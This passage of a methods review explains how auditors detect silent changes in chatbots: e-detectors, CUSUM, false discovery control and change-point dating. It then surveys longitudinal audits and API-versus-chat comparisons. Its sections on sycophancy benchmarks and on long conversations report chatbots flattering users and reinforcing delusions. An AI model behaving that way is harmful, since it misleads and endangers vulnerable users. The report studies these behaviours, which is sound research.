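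| Delay after 5,000 unchanged queries | 4,200 queries | 450 queries | 207 queries |

The expected delay of an e-detector is at most about ln(threshold)/g. Raising the threshold from 10,000 to 100,000 makes false alarms ten times rarer but adds only about 52 queries to this maximum. At 100 queries a day, the average time to a false alarm would rise from 100 days to almost three years, and the maximum expected delay from 2.1 to 2.6 days. An auditor with enough queries should therefore choose a high threshold. But raising the threshold adds more delay when the change in behaviour is small, because g is then much smaller.

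If the auditor knows both the old and the new distribution, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time to a false alarm. It can also use a much lower threshold than 1/α. In the refusal example, a threshold of about 275 gives an average of 10,000 queries between false alarms and reduces the delay to about 120 queries. But setting the threshold this low requires knowing the baseline exactly. When the baseline is uncertain, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 1/α, because it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM at the same threshold.

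In Li's experiments, the Page–Hinkley test, a classical detector and a variant of CUSUM, stayed within its false alarm limit after careful calibration but detected a real switch between two model judges only 8 per cent of the time. The betting test detected the switch in every run of Li's main setup. This is one comparison on one kind of change, so it doesn't show that the betting test is always better.

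*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) combines an e-detector with an adaptive bet. A program looks for a feature that distinguishes recent texts from earlier ones, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. It then bets that the next text will have more of that feature than the average text in a calibration set from before the change. The guarantee is exact only as the calibration set becomes infinitely large, but 30 texts were enough in the paper's experiments.

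They tested the method on AI-written drafts of clinical notes, and on doctors' edits to them, from the 60 days before and after a known model update at a San Francisco hospital. The adaptive detectors raised the alarm much sooner than detectors that always tracked the same feature. One version also described the change in plain language, reporting that doctors less often had to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary content after the update. This agreed with what rheumatologists reported. An outside auditor has no such stream of real notes but could use the same detector on answers to a panel.

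### Many behaviours and many systems

In Li's simulations, a mild decline confined to one topic never triggered the test on pooled scores, while separate tests for each topic detected it with the same budget. But running more tests creates more chances for a false alarm. Five behaviours and ten topics require 50 tests, so the Bonferroni correction raises the wealth threshold from 20 to 1,000. In the refusal example, this would increase the number of queries needed to detect the change on the affected topic from 67 to about 156.

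The test by Richter and colleagues can also feed several behaviour scores into one network, which learns to bet on any combination of them. This avoids the correction, but all the behaviours then share a single tolerance, so an auditor who wants to allow more change in style than in safety has to run separate tests.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which can be too strict for an auditor who monitors hundreds of endpoints and only wants a list worth investigating. The auditor can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Suppose 10 of 189 endpoints have changed, and testing each endpoint at the 5 per cent level detects all ten. The tests will also flag about nine unchanged endpoints, so almost half the list is wrong.

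The usual remedy for a single wave is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/K, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate, and reports the first r endpoints. With 189 endpoints and q = 10 per cent, a lone change needs a p-value below about 0.05 per cent, but if there are five changes, each needs a p-value below only about 0.26 per cent.

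Repeating this in every wave does not work if the auditor stops to publish at the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that any detector with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually report a change even if no system ever changes, and every change reported at that point is false. They therefore limit the false discovery rate in proportion to how long the auditor expects to monitor.

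Their procedure gives each of K endpoints its own e-detector. If the audit lasts at most H observations per endpoint, the auditor reports r endpoints when all r of their detectors have reached KH/(qr). For 100 endpoints, 1,000 queries to each and q = 10 per cent, the threshold is 1,000,000 for one endpoint and 100,000 for ten. In the refusal example, detection would then take at most about 311 queries per endpoint if one changes and 259 if ten change together. It would take 207 if the auditor monitored only one endpoint for the same time with the same risk.

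The procedure does not require the endpoints to be independent, which matters because many of them may share a host, and one faulty update could shift them all in the same hour. A stricter alternative would control the false discovery rate at every moment without any allowance for time. But according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the threshold then rises as the audit goes on, and late changes can take a very long time to detect.

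An auditor who intends to accuse a named company should use the Bonferroni correction or something equally strict. A newsroom looking for leads can accept one false lead in ten, because reporters will check every lead anyway.

### Repeated questions, weekends and slow drift

All these guarantees assume that the bet is fair given everything the auditor has already seen. Repeating a question can break that assumption. Suppose a system always refuses a fixed tenth of the questions and never refuses the rest. Its overall refusal rate is 10 per cent, as in the example. But if the auditor asks each question five times in a row, a refused question multiplies the wealth by 2⁵ = 32 and any other question by (8/9)⁵ = 0.55. The expected multiplier per question is then 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 3.7, above the limit of 1. With the questions in random order, the chance of a false alarm rises from about 4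 per cent to roughly 40 per cent.

The auditor can avoid this by making one bet on all the answers to a question together. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, bets on whole episodes because the answers within an episode depend on each other. Alternatively, the auditor can draw a question at random from the whole panel before every query, with repeats allowed. Each query then has a 10 per cent chance of a refusal, whatever the earlier answers were. This is less precise than comparing each question's answers with earlier answers to the same question.

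Regular rhythms also make bets unfair. If a system refuses 6 per cent of requests on weekdays and 20 per cent at weekends, the weekly average is 10 per cent. An e-detector that uses this average as its baseline discards its weekday losses, so a few hundred queries on one weekend could trigger a false alarm even with a threshold of 10,000. The auditor can use a separate baseline for each part of the week or make one bet per full week. A tolerance above the weekend rate would also work, but would hide real changes on weekdays. Tschisgale and Wulff's evidence for such rhythms is uncertain, so it makes sense to collect several weeks of reference answers and check whether there is a rhythm.

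Detecting slow drift requires a fixed point of comparison. If the refusal rate rises by one percentage point a month, two consecutive weeks differ by only about a quarter of a point, too little for any affordable panel to detect. Logprob tracking has the same weakness because it compares adjacent 24-hour windows, which suit sudden jumps. After four months, the refusal rate would be four points above that of the original reference sample, which is about the difference that 200 questions asked five times each can detect. The betting test from the example would take longer still, since its wealth tends to grow only once the rate passes 14.5 per cent.

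Leshin and colleagues reset the baseline after each alarm. This gives a clear record of separate changes, but a series of small changes could add up to a large one that no single comparison shows, so an auditor who resets the baseline should also keep comparing new answers with the original baseline. Both comparisons reuse a single baseline round many times, so if that round happened to be unusual, every later round can look like a change.

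If drift in accuracy matters more than drift in wording, the auditor can track the average error rate over the whole audit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this with a few human labels and many labels from another model. When the researchers gradually made the questions harder, adding the model's labels triggered the alarm much earlier, and more accurate labelling models helped more.

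### Finding the date of a change afterwards

An alarm comes some time after the change, so its date is a poor guide to what the provider did. The auditor can estimate the real date from the stored answers. For every possible split of n waves into k earlier and n − k later ones, a standard method calculates

k(n − k)/n × (average before − average after)²

and chooses the split with the largest value. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula for lists of text features.

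Suppose the refusal rates in ten weekly waves are 10, 9, 11, 10, 10, 12, 19, 21, 20 and 18 per cent. The formula gives 160 for a split after week five, 202 after week six, 138 after week seven, and lower values everywhere else. The best estimate is therefore a change between the sixth and seventh waves. A shortcut with CUSUM is to take the last time its value fell below 1 before the alarm as the rough start of the change.

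Testing the chosen split as if it had been the only candidate will often give a false alarm, because even a series of pure noise has a best split, and that split can look significant on an ordinary test. A permutation test avoids this if the auditor shuffles the waves and searches for the best split again in every shuffled series. Searching for a single split also assumes a sudden jump. If the rate rose steadily over ten weeks, the search would still return a date, probably near the middle, even though nothing in particular happened then. Plotting the series first is a simple precaution.

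The choice of method depends on how long the audit will last and what the auditor intends to do with an alarm.

| Task | Suitable method | What the auditor must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Check one announced update | One two-sample test | The number of answers |
| Watch a new version for a few weeks, with freedom to stop early | E-process | The bet and the tolerance |
| Monitor one system indefinitely | CUSUM or another e-detector | An acceptable time between false alarms |
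| Monitor many systems or topics | One e-detector each, with a joint threshold | The acceptable share of false reports and the length of the audit |
| Date a change in stored answers | Change-point analysis | Which score to examine |

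## What have audits that repeated the same questions found?

Audits with fixed questions have found many changes, but these have often been hard to interpret. Some were changes in style that looked like losses of ability, a problem that affected the first chatbot audit to attract wide attention. Others may have come from the auditors' own software.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. According to the first version of the study, from July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent.

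Critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100 per cent, and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0, though neither can tell prime numbers from composite ones. They also objected to the programming test, which failed correct code if the model had put formatting marks around it.

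Chen and colleagues then added 500 numbers that were not prime and scored the code again without the surrounding text. The table gives GPT-4's results from the revised paper, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2024.

| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 | How the answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told primes from other numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | It stopped showing its reasoning and almost always answered "not prime" |
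| Counted "happy numbers" in an interval | 83.6% | 35.2% | It stopped showing its reasoning and usually answered 1 |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% | It added formatting marks |
| Wrote code that ran without the extra text | 52% | 70% | |
| Answered multi-step questions through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% | In March it often broke the format that the program required |
| Answered medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% | 12.2% of its answers were different |
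| Answered opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | It more often declined to give an opinion |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% | Its refusals became shorter |

The critics distinguished between a model's capability (what it can do) and its behaviour (what it does when asked in a certain way). The prime-number results support them. When Chen and colleagues asked for just a yes or no, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent. Accuracy fell much further when they told it to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but the June version did not, and its answers averaged four.

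The change still mattered to anyone who relied on that instruction. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would also have seen most of it fail in June, while someone reading the same code in a chat window would have noticed little difference. The improvement from 52 to 70 per cent is only nine problems out of 50, so part of it may be chance.

A change in answer format could also make a model seem to improve. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number test rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. In March it tended to write "No" first and then correctly conclude that the number was prime, and this was marked wrong. By June it was reasoning before it answered.

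In the opinion survey, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. As a control, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The answers differed between runs in only 2.8 per cent of cases for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, so chance cannot explain most of the change.

### Twelve models during the 2024 US election

The election audit by Cen and colleagues ran from 23 July to 12 November 2024. It collected over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The table sorts its 573 election questions by topic and by whether the campaign could be expected to change the answers.

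| Topic | Answers should stay the same | Answers may change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the election works | 16 | 0 | The date of the election |
| Political issues | 17 | 69 | A candidate's position on healthcare |
| Candidates | 12 | 58 | Which candidate is most trustworthy |
| Predictions and exit polls | 0 | 274 | How a state will vote |
| The models themselves | 113 | 0 | Whether a model usually gives short answers |
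| Events, analysis and election integrity | 0 | 14 | Whether misinformation will help decide the election |

The researchers reached all twelve models through APIs. Eight had no internet access: three Claude models, four GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Perplexity's model had web search built in. The other three were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro again, each with a tool for searching Google.

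To compare thousands of differently worded answers, Cen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. The measure was the cosine distance, which for two lists u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

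A lasting change in the answers usually appears as a step in a chart of these distances. Cen and colleagues found three main steps in the models without search, but could explain only one. That step came on 2 October, when OpenAI switched the name "GPT-4o" from the May snapshot to the August one and its answers changed. No other model changed in the same way.

On 3 September, several Claude and GPT models changed at once, especially in their predictions and exit-poll answers. The differences were small. Before then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had typically begun its answers about vote shares with "It's not possible to accurately predict specific vote percentages", but afterwards it began with an apology.

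Two competitors are unlikely to have altered their systems on the same day, and the audit requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a dated snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed. The researchers also switched to a new version of Perplexity's model on 3 September, so they may have been editing their own software at the time. A change in the audit's software is therefore a serious possibility, although that explanation would have to account for why Gemini did not change.

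Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions that the election campaign could affect but not on the others. For example, it still declined to predict the vote by income but now added that poorer voters may lean Democratic. The model had no access to news. New election safeguards could have caused the change, but Cen and colleagues found no announcement of them and no other clear cause.

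Another abrupt change appeared in mid-October, in GPT-4o with search. More of its answers were then reaching the audit's 128-token limit, often while the model was still summarising the question. The same limit may have hidden changes in Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search, whose truncated answers all looked alike.

The method can miss a change in the middle of the period. If a model gave one answer until about 17 September and another from then on, both answers would be equally far from the overall average, and the chart would show no step. Comparing each day with a reference sample from July would avoid this.

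Some answers also fluctuated from day to day without settling at a new level, most noticeably those of Gemini 1.0 Pro. Cen and colleagues could not explain this, because the temperature was 0 and the model had no internet access. Varying server load is a likely cause.

The researchers also looked for effects of Kamala Harris's nomination on 5 August. Afterwards, the models associated Joe Biden less with almost every trait. "Charismatic" and "popular" moved mainly to Harris, while "competent" and "trustworthy" moved mainly to Donald Trump. These results are averages across models with and without search, and some models changed during the periods covered, so the results cannot show that the nomination caused the shifts.

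Many models refused to predict the winner, but their exit-poll answers implied a prediction. Suppose a model's answers put the share of voters who call crime a minor factor at 60 per cent among Harris voters, 30 per cent among Trump voters and 48 per cent overall. If h is Harris's share of a two-way vote, then 0.60h + 0.30(1 − h) = 0.48, so h = 60 per cent. For each exit-poll question, Cen and colleagues solved a three-candidate version of this equation. The implied winner changed from question to question, so the models had no consistent hidden forecast.

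### Changes that users were not told about

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, the audit that recorded GPT-5's brief rise in refusals about abortion. The system asks each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, using a fixed version of each page so that later edits cannot affect the results. In September 2025, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent.

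GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 in almost every category, as OpenAI had said it would, and DeepSeek often refused topics sensitive in China, as was already known. But Dai and colleagues also saw an unannounced change: GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose substantially in August 2025.

On 15 August, the audit system began shortening any text that GPT-4.1 refused to repeat because of its length, and then asking again. Such refusals made up 103 of the model's 166 in the first round. The change should have reduced refusals, so it is unlikely to explain the rise.

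However, the 52 categories average only about 60 pages each, and in a category of 40 pages a single extra refusal raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points. With so many categories and several models, a few sudden rises are likely even if nothing has changed. The system also recognises most refusals by phrases that the researchers collected in each model's first round, so if a model starts refusing in different words, its refusal rate may appear to fall.

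For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using chat interfaces as ordinary users do. He asked them to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 imaginary reforms. Each rating came with a confidence score and a short comment. He identified three changes in the services.

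| Chatbot | When its answers changed | What changed | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested | When asked, it gave August instead of January 2026 as the end of its training data |
| Mistral's Vibe | From 27 September | Average confidence about the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and comments on them almost tripled in length | One menu option had a new name, and another disappeared the next day |
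| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | At one setting, ratings of "no effect" rose from 0.3% to 8% | Nothing |

The evidence for the Mistral change is the strongest. On every day after the change, confidence was lower and comments were longer than on any day before it. Mistral mentioned in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new interface in stages, so the update was not entirely silent. But users could not have learned from the notes when their own accounts would move or which model would answer afterwards.

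For Sonnet 5, Vasilyev grouped the days by the date the model gave for the end of its training data and compared its other answers between the groups. A permutation test over all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29 gave p-values below 0.0001 for comment length and for how contested the reforms were. A model's answers about its own training are unreliable, but here the date changed together with the other answers. On 22 September, the model briefly gave the January date again, and both measures returned to normal.

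The finding for Opus 5 is less certain because Vasilyev found the unusual days by looking at the results. He therefore also compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all later days, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. The results for the two settings of Opus 5 also moved together, with a correlation of 0.93, which points to a shared cause. Anthropic published no change to the model's system prompt during the month.

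These changes moved the scores but did not overturn the main results. All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order throughout: Obama, Biden, Trump's first term, Trump's second. For most configurations, answers given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than answers from different companies' chatbots on the same day. The audit itself probably caused part of the day-to-day difference, because Vasilyev shuffled the items every day but used the same order for both runs on a given day.

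### Are chatbots moving to the right?

*Changing Tunes*, the 36-week study of political drift presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, questioned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week about real changes in regulation across 12 political topics. The answers were generally neutral but moved slightly to the right over time, more for some models and topics than others. The shifts often coincided with new releases. The answers also became less certain and more hedged.

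The extra hedging may explain part of the rightward shift. Suppose a scale runs from −1 for left to +1 for right, and a model takes a position in 40 per cent of its answers, with an average score of −0.5. If the other answers score 0, the overall average is −0.20. If the model later takes a position in only 30 per cent of its answers, the overall average moves right to −0.15, even though the answers that take a position still average −0.5. An auditor can distinguish more hedging from a change in the positions taken by reporting the share of neutral answers and the average score of the rest.

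In two comparisons of OpenAI's models, newer models appeared less left-leaning than older ones. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,000 answers to political questionnaires from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. *"Turning Right"?* analysed more than 3,000 runs of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social scale. Newer versions of ChatGPT stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart but moved significantly to the right within it.

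The agreement between these studies makes a real shift more likely, at least for OpenAI's models. But a model that has become less left-leaning is not necessarily right-leaning. Questionnaires also measure how a model responds to a list of statements, and its answers may show a different pattern when a voter asks about a tax proposal.

### Comparing releases and following one name

Aksoy and colleagues requested models by dated identifiers, and the 2023 study of ChatGPT also compared dated snapshots. With dated snapshots, an auditor can question all the versions on the same day, using the same software and grader, so instrument drift is much less of a problem. Other researchers can repeat the test for as long as the provider keeps the snapshots available.

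Comparing labelled snapshots of a model cannot reveal a silent update under an unchanged name. The 2023 study showed that two labelled versions of GPT-4 behaved differently, but not that OpenAI had secretly altered either one, or when customers who used an alias moved from one to the other. To detect such changes, an auditor has to test the same model name repeatedly. Chauvin and colleagues did this and found undisclosed changes at endpoints, and another team saw ChatGPT-5's behaviour in long conversations reverse within two months.

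*Changing Tunes* combines the two approaches, because it followed three providers as they released new versions. Its results therefore reflect the experience of people who always use the latest model, but the trend also depends partly on when each company released its models.

Fan and colleagues ran open models on their own computers, comparing three successive releases from each of four families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five tests covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 points between successive releases, 3.6 times the 2.22 points they would have expected from chance alone.

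The newer model did worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons. Six of those declines were smaller than 2.22 points, so they may be noise. Other changes were much larger. On a test of bias, Gemma's score rose from 30.3 to 65.0 per cent between its second and third models. Qwen's score on a truthfulness test fell from 51.3 to 24.7 per cent, and its third model did worse than its second on all five tests.

Such a broad decline could reflect the test setup as well as the model. Fan and colleagues compressed every model to four bits and stopped each answer after 64 tokens. In one of the three prompt formats, they asked for reasoning and took the last option letter in the reply as the answer. A newer model that reasons longer could reach the token limit before its conclusion, and the program might then score a letter from the middle of the reasoning.

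A model with a newer name is also not always a later release. The second and third Yi models came out at the same time, but one had 6 billion parameters and the other 9 billion, so the difference between them reflects size, not drift over time. Fan and colleagues therefore conclude only that each new release should be retested instead of carrying over an old score, and they do not extend this conclusion to larger models or closed APIs.

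### What can a trend show when the questions change?

News organisations and fact-checkers often need new questions, because a false claim that matters this month may be forgotten by the next. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Metaxa and Engler cite its result from late 2025, when ten leading models presented such claims as true 35 per cent of the time. They also cite a BBC study from earlier that year, in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news with access to BBC articles. The chatbots introduced factual errors in 19 per cent of their answers.

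These two figures do not show that chatbots became less accurate during 2025, because NewsGuard deliberately asked about false claims, while the BBC asked ordinary news questions and judged the answers against its own reporting. Even two rounds of the same audit can be hard to compare. Suppose each round uses ten new claims, and the share of chatbots that repeat a claim varies between claims with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The choice of claims alone then gives the difference between two rounds a standard error of about 10 points. Testing more chatbots would not reduce this error, because they would all get the same ten claims.

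A rising error rate could therefore mean that the chatbots got worse, that the new claims were more convincing, or that more false articles about those claims had appeared online for the chatbots to find. An increase in false articles would be a problem for users even if no company had changed its system. Refusals also make the error rate harder to interpret, because a chatbot that stops declining questions may both repeat more false claims and correct more of them.

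The BBC later took part in an international study with the European Broadcasting Union. New languages, broadcasters and reviewers can all affect the error rate in an expanded audit like this. A fair comparison with the earlier round would use only the broadcasters, chatbots and types of question common to both, and would have the same people grade a sample of old and new answers together.

Audits with new questions are better at showing how chatbots handle current news, and they allow fair comparisons between chatbots within a round. To measure change between rounds as well, auditors could repeat some of the questions each time. False claims that have circulated for years, such as those about vaccines or past elections, would work well because the correct answers are unlikely to change. Auditors would still need to report the results for these questions separately, since companies may have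 trained their models to correct well-known falsehoods but not new ones.

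## Do answers from an API or a test account represent what users receive?

Most auditors query models through an API even when they want to know what people read in an app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily), 96 per cent of which relied mainly on APIs. For AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues also use OpenAI's API to estimate how strictly the ChatGPT website moderates content.

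The evidence from 2026 does not support assuming that answers from an API or a test account match what users receive, or that any difference between them stays constant. If the answers matched, auditors could use one in place of the other. A constant difference would do little harm to an audit that only looks for change.

### Nine benchmarks through both routes

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford sent the same 1,458 prompts to seven chat systems and to the corresponding API models. They ran five trials of each between 6 March and 24 May 2026. The chat systems were two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes.

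The researchers tried to remove every difference except whether a prompt went through the chat window or the API. They opened new accounts with the same subscription for each provider, switched off memory and chat history, and started every trial with a fresh browser profile. They disabled web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they began every Gemini prompt, including those sent through the API, with a request not to search the web. For each question, their software prepared all the chat windows and API requests, then submitted them within seconds of each other so that an update was unlikely to come between them. It reduced the chat answers to plain text and scored both sets the same way.

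The team could match chat systems to API models only approximately, because providers rarely disclose which snapshot a chatbot runs. It relied on documentation, release information and the names in the menus, and paired GPT-5.3 Instant with the alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest, for example. If a provider ran a different version in the app, part of the measured gap comes from comparing different models.

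The table gives the average scores of the seven systems. The last test uses conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each conflict appears twice, told once by each side, and a system fails if it sides with the writer both times.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% |
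| HellaSwag | How everyday scenes continue | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA | Sycophancy in moral conflicts | 79.1% | 67.2% |

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in chat, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in chat, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The API score was significantly higher in 40 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and significantly lower in two, both with GPT-5.3 Instant. More than a third of the average gap comes from one benchmark, AITA, which measures sycophancy rather than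 accuracy in the usual sense. On the other eight benchmarks, the gap averages about 2.4 points.

For a few combinations of model and test, scores dropped far more than average between the API and chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6 per cent of the AITA conflicts through the API but 44.2 per cent in chat. GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 94.0 to 75.0 per cent on WinoGrande, but the size of that drop had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five trials, so a temporary fault or an unusual account may have caused part of it.

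Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.4 Instant, both through the API, and found an average difference of 4.5 points per benchmark, ignoring direction. Averaged the same way, GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 5.0 points between the API and chat. They conclude that moving to the chat interface can hurt as much as downgrading by a full version. But "downgrading" is misleading, because the newer Instant model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks. The comparison shows that switching from the API to chat can change scores about as much as switching versions.

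Chat answers were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both correct or both incorrect 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent of the time in chat. ChatGPT accounts for most of this 2.1-point difference, and the gap for the three Claude models was one point or less. If a system answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs match with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the variance within a question, w = p(1 − p), is half the rate of disagreement. It was 0.0155 through the API and 0.026 in chat. An auditor with a fixed panel therefore needs about 1.7 times as many answers in chat for the same precision, and about 2.6 times as many for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

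According to the paper's main text, every question started a new chat, but according to an appendix, the 200 BBQ questions shared one session, so later questions came with conversation history. This probably matters little, because scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Instant changed by less than a point when the team repeated BBQ with a fresh chat for each question. The team also found no significant difference between accounts with the same subscription. The hour of the day explained at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation within questions, so the large daily rhythm that Tschisgale and Wulff reported for GPT-4o is probably uncommon.

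### Can API settings reproduce the chatbot?

The gap would matter little if a developer could copy the chatbot's settings into an API request. Wang and colleagues first tried this for five of the seven systems, using publicly circulating system prompts that supposedly come from the chat products. The results were erratic, as four examples show.

| System and benchmark | API | API with circulated prompt | Chat |
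|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

The prompt reproduced the chat score almost exactly on WinoGrande, overshot it for Gemini on AITA, and moved the other two scores further from their chat scores. The paper reports an average gap size of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. A plain average of the 45 gaps in its appendix is lower, at 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but also shows no improvement. With the prompts, agreement between runs fell nearly to the chat level, so system prompts may explain some of the inconsistency of chat answers. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still be a cause of the accuracy gap.

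Next, the team varied the temperature, a related sampling setting and the amount of reasoning. Accuracy changed significantly in none of the eight series of tests that varied sampling settings, and in only one of the eight that varied reasoning. However, these tests used only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were already small. Nobody has tested whether more or less reasoning would reproduce the large gaps on AITA and WinoGrande.

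### Long conversations with ChatGPT

Benchmark questions take one turn, but many of the worst reported harms from chatbots followed long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Princeton, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They wrote 14 opening messages, most of which involved conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania, and tested each one on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, once through the API and once through the chat interface. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. For the chat tests, research assistants copied every message between the two models by hand.

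Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
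| Helpful behaviour | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in chat. ChatGPT-5 showed slightly less through the API, but the difference is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. An API audit would have overstated the improvement between the two models, because harmful behaviour fell by 85 per cent through the API and by 69 per cent in chat. The gap for ChatGPT-4o also depended on the length of the test, since it was largest early on and had closed after about 15 turns.

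OpenAI offered these API models specifically so that outsiders could evaluate the models ChatGPT uses. Kirgis and colleagues note that the API and ChatGPT could still differ in several ways, including their system prompts, filters and compression. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive conversations to a different model, and the researchers found no sign that the API does this.

The team found the reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour that Kaplan describes by comparing their API results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run of the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-5 graded both rounds. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both, so a change in the test setup is a less likely explanation. However, gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias that follows the model used in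 ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have pointed it at a new snapshot.

The study ran only 14 conversations per condition, a small sample, and tried each opening once per condition. The raters agreed only modestly, with a correlation between their scores of 0.41 across individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. For harmful advice, the correlation was 0.09. The main results held when GPT-5 did the grading instead. Kimi K2's messages may differ from those of real people in distress, who often talk to a chatbot for much longer than 20 turns.

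### Shopping and health advice

When answers draw on web search, chat and API answers can differ in their sources as well as their content. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT and Gemini in September 2026. Their software sent each question to the API as soon as it had captured the chat answer, typically within 0.2 seconds.

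Citations vary by chance alone, so the comparison needs a baseline. The table gives the average overlap between the websites cited in two answers to the same question, calculated as the number of sites cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either.

| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Two chat answers | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Two API answers | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| One chat answer and one API answer | 12.0% | 14.8% |

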